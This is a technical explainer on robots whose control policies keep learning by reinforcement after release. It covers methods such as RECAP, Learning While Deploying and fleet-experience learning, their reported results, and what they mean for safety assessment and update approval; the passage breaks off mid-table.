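# Robots that keep learning by reinforcement after release, and how to keep them safe

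## What changes when a robot keeps learning after release

Most robots run control software that stays the same until an engineer replaces it. Some robots now record their attempts at the job, and their developers use the recordings to train the software further, often by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves through trial and outcome. A robot approved in January may behave differently in April, because newer software has replaced the version that passed the tests. How much its behaviour can change depends on which parts of the robot the learning can change, and this differs considerably among the several arrangements that developers call "learning".

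### The parts of a learning robot

A robot arm might pack boxes in a warehouse. Its cameras show an open carton and a tray of goods. It has to place the goods in the carton, fold the flaps and push the carton onto a belt.

The arm's policy is the learned program that turns what the arm senses into what it does next. Researchers write it as π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. Here o is a set of camera images plus the joint angles, and a is often a short sequence of movements. The policy is a neural network, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it responds. With different parameters, the arm can move differently when it sees the same carton in the same light.

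Many newer policies are vision-language-action models: large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pack this order", and output robot movements. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually build them, by taking a network that already handles images and text and training it further on robot data. Much of that data comes from people steering a robot arm by remote control, for example to pack many cartons. The network learns to copy the operators, which is called imitation learning.

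Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number that measures how well an attempt went. The packing arm gets 1 if the carton leaves closed with everything inside, and 0 otherwise. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) used a 1-or-0 reward of this kind for robots that sorted office waste. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T], where the average is over all the attempts that the policy would produce. In practice, training makes actions that lead to higher reward more likely.

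A single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which movement earned it. *π*0.6* (2025), a web article by the robot-learning company Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a robot that picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle and only later fails to insert it. Developers deal with this by training a value function, which estimates how well the task will turn out from a given situation. It is written V(o_t) = E[r_t + … + r_T], the expected reward still to come if the robot continues with its present policy. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the estimated chance of success. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 while the packing arm reaches for a bottle, and falls to 0.6 once the arm holds the bottle by its cap. The carton may not fail for another minute, but the drop of 0.3 already marks the grasp as a poor action. Amin,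 Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call this change in value the advantage in the accompanying technical paper, also titled *π*0.6*, and use it to label each recorded action as better or worse.

### Four cases, three months on

A frozen policy's parameters do not change while the robot is in service, and nothing carries over from one carton to the next. Three months after the tests, the same observation still yields the same action, or the same spread of possible actions. The robot's results can still change if its working conditions do. The warehouse may have a new carton supplier, the gripper pads may have worn, and summer sun may cast glare across the tray. Herzog and colleagues note that any learned policy does worse when conditions differ from those of its training, and Zhang and Anwar, in a 2025 blog post from the University of Southern California, warn that minor changes of scene or task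 can disrupt even leading vision-language-action models.

A policy can also adapt through memory or context while its parameters stay fixed. Torne and colleagues gave a vision-language-action model up to 54 seconds of recent camera images and a running written summary of up to fifteen minutes, so that a robot can try another grasp after failing to pick something up. If that memory is cleared after every carton, the arm starts each carton on day ninety exactly as it did on day one. In *Robota-Embed* (2026), by contrast, a store of past attempts lasts and grows between rounds, while the models and the controller stay fixed. The store includes failed attempts, which the system can retrieve when a new situation resembles the old one. *BetaMem* (2026) describes a system that also revises its own rules for keeping and retrieving memories after a failure, and each accepted revision applies to later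 episodes. An inspector who compared such a robot's weights with those on file would find them identical, although three months of stored episodes might have changed the order in which the arm packs.

The word "frozen" can also mislead. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a method that leaves a large policy unchanged and steers it towards new tasks with one small added module. A developer could truthfully call the large policy frozen. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, count updating any neural component in service as changing parameters, even if the rest of the system stays the same. Their definition is safer for anyone who has to approve the robot.

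Learning in rounds changes the policy itself, but only at intervals. Robots collect experience with one version of the policy, and developers retrain it offline and send the new version to the robots. Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, works this way. After three months, the packing arm might be running its fourth version, and every parameter might differ from those the assessor saw. But the policy does not change between releases, and somebody can test each new version and reject it before it is released.

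Under continuous updating, the training program trains the policy on experience as it arrives and sends new versions to robots while they work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, argue for this approach, saying that a cycle of collecting data, training and releasing reacts too slowly to new conditions. The largest example among recent papers is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), in which up to 96 robots pooled their attempts and success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Its updates are not strictly reinforcement learning, because the software copies actions from successful attempts and uses the failures to choose which successes to copy most. Robots on the same task share a policy but may run different versions at the same moment, so an investigator would need to know the robot and the time to identify which version was running. Three months of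 continuous updating is an extrapolation, however, because Wang and colleagues say that their procedure typically needs only a few hours of real-world interaction.

How long a change lasts is separate from where the robot stores it. Huang and colleagues point out that an external memory can persist for months without any training, while an operator can wipe a change to the weights after each task. To find out where a change is stored, they suggest clearing the running memory, blocking the retrieval of stored episodes, or restoring the earlier weights, and seeing which of these makes the new behaviour disappear.

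### Why developers want learning in the field

Physical Intelligence says that demonstrations alone readily produce a robot that succeeds half of the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. The usual explanation is compounding errors. The packing arm places its gripper slightly off and tips a bottle over. The operators seldom tipped bottles in their demonstrations, so the training data contain few examples of what to do next. The policy then makes a larger mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in its training data.

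*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can compound when a policy learns from demonstrations. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations the demonstrations cover. Over a task of T steps, it makes about Tε mistakes if it stays in those situations, but in the worst case it makes about T²ε. This is because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, each with a chance of about ε, and all the remaining steps, at most T of them, may then go wrong too. If packing a carton takes 100 steps and the policy errs once in 1,000 steps, it makes about 0.1 mistakes per carton in the first case and 10 in the worst case.

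Theoretical results for robots have since become more pessimistic. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) compared programs that choose from a list, such as chess moves, with machines whose movements vary continuously. They proved that a smooth, deterministic policy trained only on demonstrations can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system naturally damps out disturbances. In such well-damped systems, policies can avoid this exponential growth if they commit to several movements at a time, use diffusion (which generates a movement by gradually refining random noise), or learn from demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. Many current robot policies have at least one of these features, so the result is better read as a warning about the worst case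 than as a forecast for a particular robot.

The standard remedy is DAgger, a procedure proposed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The learner's own policy controls the robot, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reaches, and the developer adds these examples to the data and retrains. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the expected number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task. When a person takes over a robot during a task, the intervention yields similar training data.

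Compounding errors are a reason to train on the robot's own attempts, but they don't favour reinforcement learning in particular or require learning after release. DAgger, a form of imitation, also trains on the robot's own attempts, and the negative result of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers reinforcement learning that uses only expert recordings. A developer could gather the robot's attempts in a test hall before release.

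Developers argue for reinforcement learning partly because human correction has limits. Physical Intelligence observes that a person must notice the right moment to step in and then show a good recovery, which works for large mistakes but less well for fine detail. Amin and colleagues add that a policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations. The argument for continuing to learn after release is that robots then meet more varied conditions. Wang and colleagues write that deployment "is not a fixed test distribution", because customers bring new objects, layouts and rare failures that were absent from the test halls. These developers are defending their own methods, but the point about variety is hard to dispute. It is also a problem for them, because situations missing from the training data are likely to be missing from the pre-release tests too.

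### Robots that practised before 2025

Robots were learning from their own attempts before the current models existed. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data* (2016) describes how Google researchers ran between 6 and 14 robots at a time for two months and collected about 800,000 attempts to grasp household and office objects. The robots began with random motor commands, which succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts. The researchers retrained the network four times during collection and used each new version to gather more data. People only had to switch the system on and replace the objects in the bins. A later Google system, QT-Opt, applied reinforcement learning to more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

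Herzog and colleagues, at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots, then used the approach outside the laboratory. Over 24 months, 23 mobile robots sorted waste in three office buildings, while 20 robots at practice stations received the latest policy every week. The training data totaled 9,527 hours of robot experience. The best design sorted about 84% of misplaced objects in difficult test scenes, and the fleet reduced contamination in the offices' waste bins by up to 53%.

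Robots that practised alone were also held back because somebody had to put everything back after each attempt. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab reports that people might have to do this as often as once a minute, and that standard reinforcement learning performed markedly worse with fewer resets. Without resets, the learner stayed near situations with high reward and explored too little. The Stanford researchers therefore trained a second policy to undo the task. For the packing arm, that would mean learning to unpack. *Self-Improving Robots*, which Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2023, tested the idea on a real arm with tasks such as hanging a cloth on a hook, and reported success rates 30% to 70% above those of imitation alone. According to the Stanford post, this took around 20 hours of practice and fewer than 50 resets by a person.

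In *Fully Autonomous Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Mobile Manipulation*, Orbik, Sun and Devin trained a robot to tidy rooms as it worked. Their hand-written controller worked well on balled white socks but did poorly on a patterned white carpet, and the learned policy eventually outperformed it. Resets still take work. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, human operators reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

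### What a safety assessment takes for granted

A conventional safety assessment describes a machine at one moment, such as a particular arm running a particular version of its software, and how it moved during certain tests. The assessment stays useful as long as the machine stays close to that description. Ordinary machines change through wear and modification, so owners inspect them and, after a large enough change, have them reassessed. A robot that learns after release changes by design, and may do so many times a year.

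The robot's behavior can also change without looking like a fault. A packing arm whose success rate climbs from 80% to 98% might now swing faster between tray and belt, or reach over a part of the table that the old version never crossed. Neither the success rate nor a 1-or-0 reward for finished cartons would reflect these changes, but an assessment that relied on the old movements would no longer apply.

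Repeating the whole assessment for every version quickly becomes impractical. Herzog and colleagues sent a new policy to their practice robots every week, and their final evaluation took 4,800 trials in 240 arrangements of waste. Zhang and Anwar consider exhaustive testing across many tasks infeasible, and they leave open how to track performance as policies evolve in the real world. An assessor therefore has to rely on the parts of the robot that learning cannot alter and on the procedure for deciding when a new policy may be installed, since both remain in place from one version to the next.

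## Learning in rounds: collect experience, retrain, release the next version

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published a training method called RECAP, along with π\*0.6, the vision-language-action model the company trained with it. RECAP stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin and colleagues tested the method on robots that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes.

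### Before the first round

Much of the training happens before any robot practises the task. The developers pretrain the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. RECAP already uses offline reinforcement learning during this pretraining, which works from recordings alone. The developers train a value function on the demonstrations, use it to label each recorded action as better or worse, and then train the policy on the actions together with their labels. According to the paper's appendix, about 30% of the demonstration data gets the "better" label.

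Next, the developers fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of a single task, such as assembling boxes. They label every action in these demonstrations as good, so this step is ordinary imitation learning. The result is a starting version that can attempt the task but does not reliably succeed.

### Collecting attempts and judging them

Robots then attempt tasks using this starting version, sometimes without help. On other attempts, an expert watches and can take over by remote control to prevent a serious failure or show how to recover from a mistake. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the task. When the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, the expert did not intervene, because the robot had become nearly as fast as the expert and was hard to correct.

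A person judges each finished attempt. The criteria for laundry include the quality of the fold and where the garment ends up, and those for boxes include damage and whether the stack is stable. The developers combine these judgments into a single label, success or failure. The reward r_t is −1 at every step before the last, which penalizes longer attempts. At the last step it is 0 after a success and −C_fail after a failure, where C_fail is a large constant.

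C_fail determines the trade-off between reliability and speed in training. Suppose a shortcut saves 50 steps but raises the chance of failure by ten percentage points. If C_fail is 1,000, the added risk carries an average penalty of about 100, which outweighs the 50 steps saved, so training discourages the shortcut. If C_fail is 300, the average penalty is only about 30, so training favours the shortcut. The formula has no term for force or for how close the gripper came to someone's hand, so these count only if the person judging the attempt treats them as failures.

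### Finding the movement that mattered

RECAP uses the value function for credit assignment, which means working out which of the many movements in an attempt caused its result. Once an attempt is over, the training program can count how many steps remained at each moment, and it trains the value function to predict that number from the camera images and the written instruction. For failed attempts, the target is a large negative value.

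The advantage of an action compares the prediction before it with the prediction N steps later:

A(o_t, a_t) = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Suppose that a robot is folding a carton, and the value function predicts another 200 steps to completion. Each step costs 1, so V = −200. Ten steps later the robot has creased a flap cleanly, and the prediction is 180 steps. The advantage is

−10 + (−180) − (−200) = +10.

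The robot spent ten steps and came twenty steps closer to finishing. But if the flap springs back and the prediction rises to 215 steps, the advantage is

−10 + (−215) − (−200) = −25.

Here the robot spent ten steps and ended up fifteen steps further from finishing. A prediction of 190 would give an advantage of zero, meaning the work went as expected. Amin and colleagues look 50 steps ahead when they retrain on a task, which is about one second of movement if each step is one command to the arms. They also scale the values to between −1 and 0 so that long and short tasks are comparable.

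The method can find a mistake inside a successful attempt. In one laundry recording from Amin and colleagues, the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a shirt the robot has already folded. The robot refolds the shirt and succeeds. The value function still gives the swing a negative advantage, whereas with the success label alone, the swing would have counted as good behavior.

The training program then turns each advantage into a label, I_t, which is positive if A(o_t, a_t) > ε and negative otherwise. The developers choose the threshold ε separately for each task. With a threshold of +4, the clean crease in the example gets a positive label and the flap that sprang back gets a negative one. With a threshold of +15, both get negative labels.

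Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robots' own attempts is labeled positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the starting version was reliable but slow, they used a stricter threshold that labeled only about 10% positive. A positive label therefore means that an action ranks high among the recorded actions for that task. If most of a batch went badly, some actions that left the robot further from finishing would still be labeled positive.

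Interventions are an exception. The developers label them positive whatever the value function predicts, because experts generally act well, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour. If an operator hurries and drags a carton over the edge of the table, the next version is therefore trained on that action as a good example.

Interventions could also distort the value function, which learns from all the data collected for the task. If people often rescue the robot from a situation and the attempt then succeeds, the value function may rate that situation as more promising than it is for a robot working alone. The paper does not report a test of this, but anyone approving such a robot can ask how the developer handles rescued attempts.

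### Training on good and bad actions together

RECAP keeps all the actions for training, including the negative ones, using a method called advantage conditioning. It adds each action's label to the policy's input as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the policy learns which movements go with each phrase. When the robot is at work, the software always supplies "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces movements like those labeled positive. The value function is needed only during training, not on the working robot.

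The formula behind this starts from π_ref, the mixture of behaviour in the recordings, which comes from people and from earlier versions of the policy. The improved policy is

π̂(a | o, ℓ) ∝ π_ref(a | o, ℓ) × [π_ref(a | I, o, ℓ) / π_ref(a | o, ℓ)]^β

where ℓ is the written instruction, I is the positive label, and β sets how strongly the label counts. If β = 1, the formula reduces to π_ref(a | I, o, ℓ), the distribution of actions among the positively labelled recordings.

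The packing arm from the previous section can grip a bottle by its cap or by its body. Suppose 70% of the recorded grips are by the cap and 30% by the body, and 20% of the cap grips and 80% of the body grips have positive labels. Positive body grips then make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all grips, and positive cap grips 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. With the positive label in its input, the policy should grip the body 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, of the time, compared with 30% in the recordings. With β = 2, this rises to 87%.

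Somebody can therefore change the robot's behaviour by changing β, without changing any weights. Amin and colleagues warn that high values can push movements towards the limits of what the model has learned and make them "overly aggressive". They use β = 1 by default and about 1.5 to 2.5 where they find it useful. The approval record for a policy should include β as well as the weights, because the weights alone would not show that β had changed.

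To train the network, the developers minimise

E[−log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) − α log π_θ(a | I, o, ℓ)]

over all the recorded data, where θ stands for the network's weights and α balances the two terms. The first term rewards the network for reproducing the recorded actions without a label, and the second for reproducing them with one. In practice, the developers don't tune α. They leave out the label 30% of the time, so that one network learns both distributions.

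A new version can perform worse than the one it replaces, even though π̂ is mathematically guaranteed to earn at least as much reward as π_ref. That reference policy represents the whole mixture of people and past policies, and the version now in service may be better than that mixture. The guarantee also assumes an ideal policy with correct advantages, while the robot runs a neural network trained on estimates.

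Each retraining starts from the pretrained model. The developers found that this helps to avoid drift, the gradual build-up of unwanted changes over several rounds. Because the third version is trained from the pretrained model on a larger collection of data, an assessor cannot assume that it keeps everything the second version did well. Amin and colleagues report that a retraining run took about 200 hours on average on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, with runs ranging from 20 to 520 hours. Eight chips would finish an average run in about a day.

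### What the experiments measured

The robots in the experiments had three cameras and two fixed arms, each with six joints and a simple gripper. Amin and colleagues measured both the success rate and the throughput, which is the number of successful completions per hour. The attempts in the table are those the developers collected for retraining.

| Task and time limit | Attempts collected | Result |
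|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 without help in each of two rounds | Success above 90% after the first round; throughput up 50% over both |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 without help, 287 with interventions | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success still below 90% |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 without help, 429 with interventions, in one round | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
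| Cardboard boxes, 600 seconds | 600 without help and 360 with interventions in each of two rounds | About 90% success at both folding and labelling; throughput fell, then doubled in the second round |
| One orange T-shirt, collar centred and facing up, 200 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 97% success |

The improvements for laundry and espresso are relative to the same model after it had learned from demonstrations of the task, so they come from the additional work on the robots. Part of the espresso gain may be due to the experts' corrections rather than reinforcement learning, because more than half of the attempts involved interventions. The results for T-shirts and shorts are clearer evidence for reinforcement learning, because the robots improved without any interventions. When Amin and colleagues retrained a model for that task without the robots' unaided attempts, it did worse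 than the full method. They found that the relative usefulness of interventions and unaided attempts varies from task to task.

The choice of training method mattered too. On T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used the same robot data to train policies with two established reinforcement learning methods. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies good actions more heavily than bad ones, produced a policy that had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly in small steps, was stable only under a tight limit on how far the policy could change, and it performed poorly. With both methods, the researchers struggled to improve on the model trained on demonstrations.

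The box task is the most useful example for people who approve updates, because the success rate rose in both rounds but throughput dropped after the first. A factory that judged the first new version by success rate alone would have accepted it, and its packing line would have slowed down. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the robot ran out of time.

The orange T-shirt experiment tested whether RECAP can remove one specific fault. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often led the starting version to fold it incorrectly. In the main text, Amin and colleagues report that the robot learned to avoid the fault without any interventions, but their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for this experiment. The 97% is still a strong result for one garment in one starting position, but the claim that no human corrections were involved is less certain.

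All of these figures come from the company that developed the method, and outside researchers have had to rebuild it. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction because the official code and trained models were unavailable at the time of submission. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used its own version, with a separate value function for each task and only one round of retraining. Such comparisons give some evidence about the general idea, but they can't confirm the results for π\*0.6 itself.

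Robots can also improve without further rounds. Five months after π\*0.6, Physical Intelligence released a general model with no separate specialist for each task. According to *π0.7* (2026), the model matched the specialists that the company had trained by reinforcement learning, and it had higher throughput on varied laundry and boxes. An operator's next update may therefore replace the entire underlying model, which could change far more than another round on one task.

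### The day-long runs

Physical Intelligence also filmed the robots working for hours. Amin and colleagues say in their web article that one robot made espresso drinks from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, while their paper describes 13 hours of continuous operation. Another folded 50 garments it had not encountered before, in a home that was new to it. A third assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

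These runs show that the robots could keep working without people constantly stepping in, which many earlier systems could not do. They are weak evidence of reliability, because the company chose what to film and ran no comparison. An uninterrupted run can also include spoiled drinks or badly folded shirts. The success rates come from the separate trials, in which people judged each attempt against fixed criteria.

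### Robots at customers' sites in 2026

In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two customers in *The Physical Intelligence Layer*. Weave Robotics folds laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra packs online orders in warehouses across the United States. Each customer wrote its own account and has a commercial interest in good results.

Weave measured autonomy as a percentage of total working time and counted how often its remote specialists had to intervene to get presentable folds. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in pretraining, interventions per load of laundry fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra reported 96.4% autonomy over one full shift. Its remote staff also step in when the model has trouble, and recordings of their interventions help train the next model.

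If Ultra measured autonomy in the same way as Weave, 96.4% autonomy means about 17 minutes of human control in an eight-hour shift. That could have been one long intervention or a hundred short ones, and the staff could have been dealing with a torn bag or stopping an arm from hitting something. A safety assessor would need the number of interventions and the reason for each.

Neither account is evidence about reinforcement learning in robots working for customers. The charts label the models as π0.5 and π0.6 with supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of correct behaviour. Amin and colleagues also describe the pretraining of π0.6 as supervised. The factory box experiment is a better example of reinforcement learning outside the laboratory, because the researchers collected the data where the robots were working, but the developer ran the experiment itself, with three robots.

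By October, customers could run the training themselves. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets them upload data, fine-tune a model and use it to operate their robots over the internet. Early users collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot and used the failures to decide which data to collect next. Their models learned in rounds, but by imitation rather than by reinforcement. One user, Actor, runs a wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. The announcement does not say whether anyone was supervising it remotely.

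This arrangement also affects who controls which version of the model a robot runs. For most of the applications shown, the model ran in the cloud, so an inspector examining the robot would not find the policy there. Physical Intelligence says it can rapidly update the models underlying the service. A customer should ask whether its own fine-tuned model stays fixed until the customer agrees to a change. Some early users had network problems, so a customer should also ask what the robot does if the connection fails.

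### Using the pause between versions

If each of the 960 box attempts in a round lasted the full ten minutes, three robots would need about 53 hours to complete them, and people would still have to reset the scenes and judge the results. Retraining adds perhaps another day. A well-equipped developer could finish a round in a week or two, but a robot that starts dropping a new type of bottle will keep dropping it until the next release.

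Learning in rounds lets the operator compare the old and new versions on the same tasks, with enough trials to tell a real difference from chance, and reject the new one. The collected data may still be usable after a rejection. Because each retraining starts from the pretrained model, the developer can remove suspect recordings and try again while the robots keep using the version that passed.

RECAP does not include this check. In the published procedure, each retrained policy goes straight back to the robots to collect the next batch of data, so the operator has to add the test before the policy is redeployed. The pause between rounds may also disappear. Amin and colleagues say they chose offline rounds "out of convenience" and consider real-time updating a promising direction. *SOP* (2026) has already run RECAP in a system that sends out new parameters every 25 training steps, and Physical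 Intelligence released its own online method in March 2026.

An operator who relies on the pause should therefore require by contract that no new version, base model or β setting be installed on a working robot until the operator has tested and accepted it, and that the previous version stay available for rollback. The drawback for a packing arm with people nearby is that it will spoil some extra cartons while everyone waits for the next release.

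## Updating the policy while the robots work

Continuous updating removes the pause between versions, so each new policy reaches the robots without being tested first. Four systems published in 2026 work this way, but they differ in how much of the policy the training can change and in how they select which actions to favour.

### Learning While Deploying

Wang and colleagues at the robot maker AgiBot, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Columbia University developed a system called Learning While Deploying. In their experiments, 16 two-armed robots shared one policy across eight tasks. Four robots handled the four grocery-restocking tasks. The other 12 worked in groups of three, with one group each for brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes.

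Training starts offline, with 652.5 hours of recordings. About half of these are expert demonstrations. Another 128 hours show attempts by earlier policies, and 188 hours are "play", in which an operator deliberately explores ways to fail. Failures make up about a third of the collection. Reinforcement learning can use them, as plain imitation cannot, to estimate which situations tend to end badly.

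The robots then begin work, and a loop runs for as long as the training lasts:

1. Each robot runs the current policy, which produces one second of movement at a time. An operator can take over when the robot needs correcting.
2. The attempt ends in success, failure or a timeout. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The robot uploads the whole recording, known as an episode, to a central training program called the learner.
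3. The learner trains on small batches, drawn about equally from the old recordings and the new episodes.
4. After every 50 training steps, the learner publishes a new policy. Each robot loads it once its current attempt is over.

In an eight-hour run with all 16 robots, an episode typically became available to the learner 41 seconds after the robot finished it, and a new policy typically reached a robot 38 seconds after publication.

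Robots load new policies only between attempts, so each attempt runs on a single version, which makes accidents easier to reconstruct. But the published procedure has no test between training and release. It also trains on pooled episodes from all eight tasks, so an hour of tea-making can change how a robot opens a freezer door. Someone who checked only the task that prompted an update would miss part of its effect.

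While the robots work, training changes only the part of the policy that generates movements and leaves fixed the part that interprets images and instructions. The updates therefore need less computation, and the model keeps what it already recognises. This gives an assessor little reassurance about safety, however, because training still changes the movements, which can injure someone.

### How the learner rates an action

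The value function in the previous sections rates a situation. Learning While Deploying also trains a critic, written Q(s, a), which rates a particular movement a in a situation s. With a reward of 1 for success, the rating is roughly the chance that the task will succeed if the robot makes that movement. The learner trains the critic towards this target:

y = r_t + γ^H × Quant_τ(V(s_{t+H}))

Here r_t is the reward during the movement, and s_{t+H} is the situation when the movement ends, H = 30 control steps later. The discount γ is 0.9999, which makes a later success worth slightly less. V is now the distribution of the critic's ratings of the movements recorded for that situation, instead of a single number. The quantile Quant_τ is the lowest rating such that at least a share τ of the movements are rated at or below it.

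Suppose the packing arm has just lifted a bottle, and the recordings contain ten ways of continuing. The critic rates seven of them at 0.3 and three at 0.9, for an average of 0.48. With τ = 0.6 the quantile is 0.3, because 70% of the ratings are no higher than that. With τ = 0.9 the quantile is 0.9, so the same lift looks excellent instead of mediocre.

The argument for a high τ is that the lift should get credit for the good continuations it makes possible, because the robot can learn to choose them. An average would hide those continuations. The quantile also keeps the target within the range of movements that a person or robot has tried. When Wang and colleagues replaced the quantile with a more conventional single estimate, the final score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

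A high τ can also make the learner too optimistic. If the arm seldom manages any of the three good continuations, the lift is worth less than 0.9. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues train two critics and use the lower rating, and they reduce τ when the ratings are widely spread. While the robots work, τ starts from 0.9 and can fall by up to 0.3. In the offline stage it starts from 0.6.

In the offline stage, the target for long tasks covers the next ten movements, so credit for a success spreads back through a long recording more quickly. Once the robots were working, Wang and colleagues found long targets less effective and used one that covered only the next movement. They suspect human interventions were the cause, because ten seconds of recording might begin with the policy's mistake and end with an operator's rescue. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the concern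 in the previous section that rescued attempts can make a bad situation look promising.

### How the ratings change the policy

The learner uses the ratings to shift the policy away from a fixed reference policy, which it trained on the demonstrations by imitation. The rule is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where λ sets how strongly the ratings count. A smaller λ gives them more influence.

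Suppose the packing arm can pick up a bottle with grasp A or grasp B. The reference policy uses A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the critic rates A at 0.5 and B at 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the two weights are

A: 0.8 × exp(0.5/0.2) = 0.8 × 12.2 = 9.7

B: 0.2 × exp(0.9/0.2) = 0.2 × 90.0 = 18.0

The new policy therefore uses grasp B 18.0/(9.7 + 18.0), or about 65%, of the time.

Wang and colleagues used a far more cautious setting on their robots, λ = 2, which would raise B only from 20% to about 23%. The reference policy stays the same throughout training, so under the rule these shifts do not compound from one update to the next. If all ratings lie between 0 and 1, the rule can change the odds between two movements by a factor of at most exp(1/2), or about 1.65. A small shift in each movement can still have a large effect on a three-to-five-minute task, because the policy produces hundreds of movements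 in that time. An approval record should include λ for the same reason it should include β under RECAP.

Applying the rule to a real policy takes some extra work because the policy forms each movement by refining random noise in several steps. The critic can show how to adjust the finished movement, but carrying that correction back through all the steps is slow and unstable. A technique called adjoint matching instead gives the network a separate target for each step.

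If the reference policy never uses a third grasp, C, the new policy never uses it either, however highly the critic rates it, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. This restricts new movements but doesn't guarantee safety, because familiar movements can also be dangerous. Suppose grasp B swings the bottle past the place where a worker now stands. The demonstrators may have used B when nobody was there, and the rule still raises its probability to 65% because the critic's rating doesn't account for danger. Familiar movements can also lead the robot into unfamiliar situations, where the reference policy may be unreliable. Even the restriction on new movements is exact only in the formula, since a network that generates movements from random noise gives almost every movement at least a tiny probability.

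### What 60 robot-hours achieved

The robots worked for four hours, which gave the learner about 60 robot-hours of new experience. The resulting policy averaged 0.95 over the eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only by imitation. On the four long tasks, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for the imitation policy.

The offline stage alone reached 0.79 on the long tasks, so nearly half of the improvement came before the robots started work. Reinforcement learning's advantage over human correction varied by task. On tea, the full method scored 0.89 and a version of DAgger scored 0.60, but on packing shoes the scores were 0.92 and 0.90.

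The average of 0.95 mixes two kinds of score and is not the share of jobs completed. For the grocery tasks, an attempt scores 1 if the robot handles the right item within the time limit and 0 otherwise. For the long tasks, evaluators score each step separately, giving 1 for a clean step, 0.5 for a step with a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for a step that fails after several tries. A robot that fails one step of an eight-step task in every attempt, but does the other seven cleanly, scores 0.875 without ever completing the task. A robot that successfully makes a pot of tea scores less than 1 if any step needed a retry. The paper gives no trial counts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

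The long tasks also took 23.75 seconds less on average than with the imitation policy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fewer hesitations and retries. The paper does not report arm speeds, so an assessor cannot tell from it whether the arms also moved faster.

### Collective Experience Learning

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October by researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, presents a simpler way to learn from a working fleet, called Collective Experience Learning. The researchers first trained a policy for each task on demonstrations and human corrections. They then took actions for the policy to copy from the robots' own successes, and used the robots' failures to guide the choice among those actions.

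One of the tasks is to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Suppose that the lid topples as the robot tries to close the box, and an operator marks the attempt as a failure. The training program takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It then searches the stored successes of all the robots for stretches with similar camera images and joint angles, allowing for some difference in pace. It picks the ten best matches, adds a second on either side of each, and gives the movements in those stretches more weight:

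w_new = 0.88 × w_old + overlap

The overlap is the fraction of the movement inside a matched stretch. A new recording starts with a weight of 0.5. After one search, a movement wholly inside a match has a weight of 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while an unmatched movement falls to 0.44. Training then picks the matched movement about 3.3 times as often. If later failures look different, the extra weight fades by 12% with each search.

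In Collective Experience Learning, the policy never copies actions from failed attempts, but it may copy mistakes from successful ones because each attempt gets a single label. RECAP's value function could identify a careless swing during a successful attempt at folding laundry, but Collective Experience Learning has no value function, so it would train the policy to imitate the swing.

The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. The table shows success rates before and after learning from the fleet. Its last column shows how six people did when they operated the robots by remote control.

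| Task | Before | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) | 90.8% |
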